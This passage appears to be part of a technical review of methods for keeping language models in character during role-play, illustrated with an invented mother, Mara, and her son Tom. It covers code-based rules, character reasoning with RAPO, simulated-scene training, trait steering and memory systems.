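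For ordinary SFT on character dialogue, under-generalisation may be as big a risk as over-generalisation. Mara might deflect Tom's first reproach in perfect style but apologise as soon as he repeats it. Deeper training might prevent this, but it would also change the model more.

Results for unsafe and sycophantic behaviour probably overstate how easily Mara's trait would spread. Villains and flatterers are common in pre-training text and treat everyone much the same way. A model can learn to play either from a few thousand examples by strengthening something it already has. It may not already have a character who apologises to neighbours but not to her son.

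Her habit should also carry over from birthdays to weddings and money, but not from Tom to a stranger. Mukherjee and colleagues measured carryover only between topics, and *The Persona Hierarchy Model* measured it only between fixed system prompts. Neither tested whether a model can learn that a trait belongs to one relationship, or what happens when the relevant context builds up over several turns. Costa and Vicente used questionnaires, so we also don't know whether the instability they found would show in a scene.

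To test this directly, researchers could train a model on Mara's scenes with Tom, including some in which she apologises freely to other people. They would then count her apologies to Tom on new topics and to new strangers, and compare how the model plays other characters before and after training. Su and colleagues' result with the cue word gives some reason to expect the contrasting scenes to help, but a cue word is much easier to recognise than a person whose forgiveness Mara needs.

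## Giving the model reasons, rules and memories

Training may never teach a model to notice that Mara needs someone's forgiveness, but a program can prompt it to check for this before every reply. Such rules can supply what a list of traits or a page of dialogue leaves out. Researchers have also had models reason as the character, practise in simulated scenes, combine trait directions while writing, and draw on stored memories of the character's past.

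### Rules that a program checks

Peng and Shang (2025), in *Codifying Character Logic in Role-Playing*, had GPT-4.1 turn each paragraph of a character's profile into a short piece of Python code. The code contains conditions, phrased as questions about the current scene. A function sends each question to the role-playing model, which answers yes, no or unknown. When a condition holds, the code adds a statement about the character's behaviour to the prompt, and the model writes its reply from those statements. Two rules for Mara might look like this:

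```
if check_condition(scene, "Does Mara owe this person an apology?"):
    if check_condition(scene, "Does Mara need this person's forgiveness?"):
        triggered_statements.append("Mara offers practical help and does not apologise.")
    else:
        triggered_statements.append("Mara apologises at once.")

if check_condition(scene, "Is this person ill or hurt?"):
    triggered_statements.append("Mara is gentle and speaks openly about the past.")
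```

The first rule covers the neighbour's fence, Tom's birthday and the widow, but it has a bug that a writer could easily miss. Python treats "unknown" as "no" here, so Mara will apologise whenever the model can't determine whether she needs forgiveness.

If Tom has a fever and mentions the birthday, both rules apply, and the model has to reconcile two conflicting statements. The writer can prevent this by checking for illness first and for an apology only if nobody is ill, so that the order of the checks shows which disposition takes priority.

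Peng and Shang tested the method on 83 characters and 5,141 scenes from fan-written summaries of six series, including *A Game of Thrones*. Llama 3.1 8B read each scene and predicted what the character would do next. GPT-4.1 gave the prediction 100 points if it agreed with the story, 0 if it contradicted the story and 50 if it did neither.

| What the model received | Main characters | Minor characters |
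|---|---|---|
| No profile | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| The whole profile as text | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Only the paragraphs relevant to the scene | 66.0 | 66.7 |
| The profile as code | 68.4 | 69.9 |

Code scored 2.4 and 4.2 points higher than the text profile. These gains are modest, but the text profile scored less than two points higher than no profile. Selecting the relevant paragraphs helped less than code did, so the benefit of code seems to come from working out what a paragraph implies for the scene.

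Switching from text to code also raised the scores of a much smaller Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, from 56.0 to 58.4 for main characters and from 59.4 to 62.6 for minor ones. Peng and Shang then gave the yes-or-no questions to a separate classifier with 0.1 billion parameters, trained on GPT-4.1's answers. This raised the scores to 60.2 and 64.3, the second of which is close to the 8-billion-parameter model's score with text. Peng and Shang argue that code helps small models most, although in these averages the larger model gained at least as much from it.

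The classifier agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 71% of new questions. It is fairly easy to judge from a scene whether someone is insulting Mara, but harder to judge whether she needs his forgiveness. GPT-4.1 also made more mistakes when writing code with nested conditions. A manual check found the code accurate and complete in 94% of cases with one level of conditions, and in 75% of the 16 cases with four levels. In a separate comparison, code worked better for scheming characters such as Littlefinger, and text worked better for emotionally expressive ones.

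The main limit is that code can enforce an exception only if the profile contains it. *Deriving Character Logic from Storyline as Codified Decision Trees* (2026) gives the example of a profile that describes someone as always brave, which becomes code that checks for a challenge and returns "brave". "Proud" would produce an equally empty rule. The paper proposes building the rules from the story instead of a profile, by pairing each scene with the character's action in it. That might uncover Mara's exception if the story included both the fence and the birthday, but a newly invented character has no story to build from.

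### Thinking as the character

Mara's rule also gives no reason for her behaviour, so it doesn't help the model if Tom forgives her before she has said anything. Having the model reason in private before it answers could help, if it reasons as Mara would. General reasoning models can be worse at role-play, which *Character-R1* attributes to their learning mostly from maths and programming.

*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* splits the private reasoning into three steps, together called Psy-CoT:

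1. **Interaction perception.** The model works out what is going on and what the other person wants.
2. **Psychological empathy.** It considers how the character's background and flaws make her feel, and how much of the feeling she would show.
3. **Logical construction.** It picks a short-term goal and a natural way for the character to pursue it, even an impulsive or unwise one.

In the kitchen scene with Mara and Tom, the steps would follow much the same chain as Mischel and Shoda's theory, from Mara's shame to the question about the boiler. When used only as a prompt, the steps raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on CoSER by 5.2%, but Qwen2.5 14B's score on another test, CharacterBench, fell slightly, from 3.77 to 3.68.

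The researchers therefore trained smaller models to reason this way, using reinforcement learning. The reward for a reply y is

R(y) = α R_format + β R_think + γ R_answer,

where α, β and γ add up to 1. A program checks the format. An LLM judge scores the reasoning for the three steps and for whether the answer follows from them, and scores the answer for conversational skill, consistency with the character, interaction with others and moving the story forward. If the format is wrong, the other two scores are zero.

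Such a reward is a problem because it applies to the whole reply. If the judge rates highly a reply in which Mara sighs, looks out of the window and asks about the boiler, training reinforces the sigh as much as the question about the boiler, even though any character could sigh. During training, the researchers saw rewards rise while stock gestures kept appearing.

Their remedy, role-aware policy optimization (RAPO), gives more weight to the words that the profile influenced. At every token, it compares the model's uncertainty with and without the profile:

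s = H(without profile) − H(with profile), where H = −Σ p log p.

H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is. A token counts as role-specific if s is at least 0.1 or at most -0.1. The model writes five replies to each prompt. Role-specific tokens get a weight of 1.1 to 1.2 in replies that score above the group's average and 0.9 in replies that score below it, which reduces the penalty for trying something in character. All other tokens keep a weight of 1.

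Entropy can miss the word that matters, as the researchers acknowledge in general terms. Suppose that without the profile the model starts Mara's reply with "I'm" 90% of the time and "Have" 10% of the time, and that the profile reverses these figures. The entropy is 0.33 both times, so s is zero and RAPO treats the first word of her evasion as generic, even though the profile changed which word she is likely to say.

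The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B on CoSER, out of 100.

| Version | Average | Character fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3 | 37.4 |
| Psy-CoT with ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.8 | 34.5 |
| Psy-CoT with RAPO | 47.7 | 37.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on CoSER's dialogue | 49.0 | 45.2 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the scenes but made the character less faithful. RAPO only restored fidelity to its starting level, so nearly all the improvement was in how human the characters seemed and how coherent the story was. RAPO did raise fidelity in two other models, by 3.6 points in Qwen3 4B and by 3.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, though ordinary reinforcement learning raised it slightly more in Llama.

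Fine-tuning on novels did much better on fidelity, which the researchers attribute to training and testing on similar data. Consistent with that explanation, the fine-tuned model scored 3.50 on CharacterBench, below both the untrained model (3.64) and RAPO (3.75).

They also trained Qwen2.5 7B with RAPO but without the reasoning steps. It averaged 44.7 on CoSER, so reasoning added about 3 points. On CharacterBench, reasoning added only 0.02. Five doctoral students compared scenes from the three RAPO-trained models with scenes from other versions. They preferred the RAPO scenes to those from the untrained models 70% of the time, and to those from models trained with other kinds of reinforcement learning 55–60% of the time. The comparison used only 20 test scenes, so the smaller margins are uncertain.

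*CRPO* (2026) also changes the reward. It rewards the task and style separately, whereas PerMix-RLVR rewarded only correct answers.

### Practising in simulated scenes

A model can also learn from the best scenes that several models have acted out. *PersonaArena* trained Qwen3-8B this way, splitting the 50 top-scoring scenes into 1,228 single steps for supervised fine-tuning. For preference training, it paired scenes in which two models had played the same person, kept the 50 pairs with the widest score gaps, and drew 665 pairs of replies from them.

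Qwen3-8B's average score rose by 22% after the supervised stage and was 28% above the original after DPO. Interaction richness, a measure of how varied and deep the responses are, improved most in the supervised stage, by 32%, followed by accuracy of behaviour, by 30%.

The results on PersonaGym help to separate manner from choice, because *PersonaArena*'s own judges didn't score them. Scores run from 1 to 5.

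| Rubric | Untrained | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected action | 3.13 | 3.63 | 3.63 |
| Linguistic habits | 3.13 | 3.50 | 3.75 |
| Persona consistency | 3.75 | 3.88 | 4.25 |

Preference training improved how the characters spoke and how well their answers matched the profile. It did nothing for what they chose to do.

On a third test, RoleBench, the trained model won 37.1% of comparisons, GPT-4.1 won 34.3%, the supervised version won 28.6% and the untrained model won none. These percentages correspond to 13, 12, 10 and 0 wins out of 35, so the trained model probably beat GPT-4.1 by a single win.

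Scoring a whole scene creates the same problem as rewarding a whole reply. A scene in which Mara is funny, patient and vivid could reach the top 50 even though she apologises to Tom midway, and the apology would become a training example. The selection also favours whatever the judges like, so training could strengthen the habit of exaggerating one trait. A developer could avoid some of this by having people pick individual replies, at least in the few scenes that define the character.

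### Whether traits can be added together

Activation steering can change how a character behaves without new examples. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted ten directions from a model, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and combined them by arithmetic. Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" raises both traits, while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" makes the character sociable but less kind.

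The amounts can change with every reply. The model reads the character's description and the latest message, then predicts an adjustment between −2 and 2 for each of the five traits. The program drops adjustments smaller than 0.5 and adds the rest to the model's activations while it writes. In principle, Mara could be gentle in one conversation and guarded in the next.

On a test of single traits scored out of 10, steering averaged 9.60, supervised fine-tuning 9.61, and a prompt containing a model-written description of the trait 9.43. These scores are so close to the maximum that the test can barely distinguish good methods. On 800 turns of conversation, an LLM judge preferred steered replies to unsteered ones 73–91% of the time, depending on the model. But the published instructions to the judge always put the steered reply first and label it as steered, which may have inflated those figures.

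The method changed some traits much less than others. At the highest setting, Qwen2.5 7B's score for "careless" rose from 2.8 to 96.2 out of 100, while its score for "self-interested" rose only from 7.7 to 20.8. This fits the finding that models play selfish characters badly, though the same method made Llama 3 8B strongly antagonistic on the other test.

Feng and colleagues present one case as a conflict between traits. Elena, a public defender with an urgent deadline, has to turn down lunch with her coworkers. The program adds 1.0 of "dependable" and subtracts 1.0 of "outgoing" and 0.5 of "compassionate". Without steering, Elena thanks them for the invitation and says she is swamped, while with steering she says, "Thanks, but I'll pass this time."

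The second reply is firmer, but the weights settled the matter before she spoke. Nothing in the sum represents being torn. Opposite traits show this most clearly, because their directions point nearly opposite ways. If v is "outgoing" and "solitary" is close to −v, then adding equal amounts of both gives

h + αv + α(−v) = h.

Someone who longs for company and dreads it in equal measure therefore comes out the same as someone who doesn't care either way.

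Less directly opposed traits can interfere too. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards each of the 171 possible pairs of 19 traits. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both became much weaker in 40. All 40 were pairs of traits that the model doesn't normally show, which may be why "outgoing" and "compassionate" combined so cleanly for Feng and colleagues, whose model was already compassionate. Zeng and colleagues steered at full strength throughout, and milder steering might cause less interference. According to *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), each direction distorts the activations that the next one acts on, and the paper proposes applying the directions one after another to correct for this.

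Even if adding traits worked perfectly, the model would still have to decide which trait Mara should show to whom. *PERSONA* prompts the model to choose whatever would be most effective for the interaction, with more agreeableness recommended for resolving conflicts and giving emotional support. If the model followed this advice when Tom brought up his birthday, Mara would become warmer and probably apologise.

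### Memories that bear on a choice

The right weights or reasons often depend on events long before the scene. A similarity search like ChatHaruhi's could miss the afternoon when Mara repaired Tom's car after a quarrel. *DREAM* (2026) criticises such systems for breaking a plot into fragments, and instead stores events as chains of cause and effect. A chain would link the quarrel to the repair, and the repair to Tom staying for supper.

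A memory system also needs to record which character each memory belongs to. *Staying In Character* (2026) points out that a fact can be relevant to a scene even when the character has no access to it.

*MemRole* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) built memories that respect this limit. It divided 75 novels into 14,844 scenes and gave each major character a pool of scenes retold from that character's point of view. The pool includes only scenes that happened before the current one and where the character was physically present. Mara's pool would leave out the scene where ten-year-old Tom waits at the window but include the later conversation in which he told her about it.

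The model then learns to reason in three steps: understand the situation, decide which memories matter and how they affect the choice, and plan the reply. The second step often involves weighing several memories, since about 65% of the turns that used any memory used more than one. Their effects could agree, conflict or do some of each. For example, Mara might remember that an apology once drove Tom out of the house, but also that he stayed when she mended something.

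A language model wrote the reasoning for the training examples after seeing what the character did in the novel, so it could have invented a plausible but wrong motive. To check for this, the researchers had an LLM judge assess 2,000 examples in which the novel states the character's thoughts or motives. The judge found the reasoning fully valid in 84% of them.

In a second stage, the model writes its own reasoning and reply. A frozen copy of the model compares them with the original and lists the faults. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the words that the copy predicts when given that list.

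The table shows some of the results, scored out of 100. The first two columns come from scenes that GPT-5.5 judged. The last two come from LifeChoice, the multiple-choice test of characters' decisions, with and without a statement of the character's motivation.

| Model | Character fidelity | Use of memories | LifeChoice | LifeChoice with motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.2 | 42.0 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
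| MemRole-8B | 40.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.6 | 45.9 | 71.7 | 94.7 |
| MemRole-32B | 56.7 | 73.0 | 79.1 | 97.7 |

The 32B model's average score across all six measures in the judged scenes rose by 15.2 points to 64.3, level with GPT-5.4 but well behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 72.5. Human raters also scored the trained model higher than the untrained one. The 8B model learned to use its memories much better but became only slightly more faithful, so recalling the right event evidently doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. When Li and colleagues removed the memory step from the 8B model, its score for memory and reasoning fell by 10 points and its dialogue score by 3.

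On LifeChoice, training improved Qwen3-32B by 7 points, while telling the untrained model the character's motivation improved it by 23. Part of that gain may come from the motivation giving the answer away. For example, "She wants to keep Tom in the kitchen without having to apologise" leaves few options besides the boiler. Li and colleagues removed such hints from their own scenes for this reason. Still, a writer who knows why Mara does something should put it in the prompt, because working it out from her past is hard for models.

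MemRole's memories come from finished novels. The researchers leave it to future work to have a character add to and revise its memories while talking to a user.

### Combining the methods

Each method repairs a different fault, so the choice depends on what goes wrong when a model plays the character.

| What goes wrong | Method | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model overlooks an exception in the profile | Rules in code | The model misjudges the condition |
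| It does what a sensible person would do | Reasoning as the character | The reasoning turns out sensible too |
| It has seen too few examples of good acting | Training on simulated scenes | The judges chose the wrong examples |
| Its tone is too mild or too strong | Trait directions | The tone changes regardless of the reason |
| The character's past has no effect on the choice | Memories the character could have | The model recalls the event and still acts out of character |

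Developers usually combine prompting with training. MemRole puts the profile, the scene and the memories in the prompt, and trains the model to reason from them. KuaiRP takes a similar approach.

When Tom mentions his birthday, a game could check Mara's rules, add "Mara offers practical help and does not apologise" to the prompt, and retrieve her memories of the quarrel and the car repair. The trained model receives these with her profile, generates hidden reasoning that she is ashamed and wants him to stay, and then writes the question about the boiler, which is all Tom sees. Each rule and line of reasoning makes him wait slightly longer for the reply.

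None of these studies tests all the parts together, and the gains from each part may not add up. When Peng and Shang gave the 8B model both code and text for minor characters, its score rose only from 69.9 to 70.0. A rule, like a profile, can't force the model to write what it tends to avoid.

Rules make it easier for a character to change. Peng and Shang had a model compare each predicted action with what happened in the story. When the two didn't match, the model found the rule responsible and rewrote it. Across eight protagonists of *A Game of Thrones*, profiles written as code improved more with these updates than profiles written as text. If Mara finally apologises to Tom halfway through the game, the program can save the scene as a memory and the writer can change one line of her first rule.
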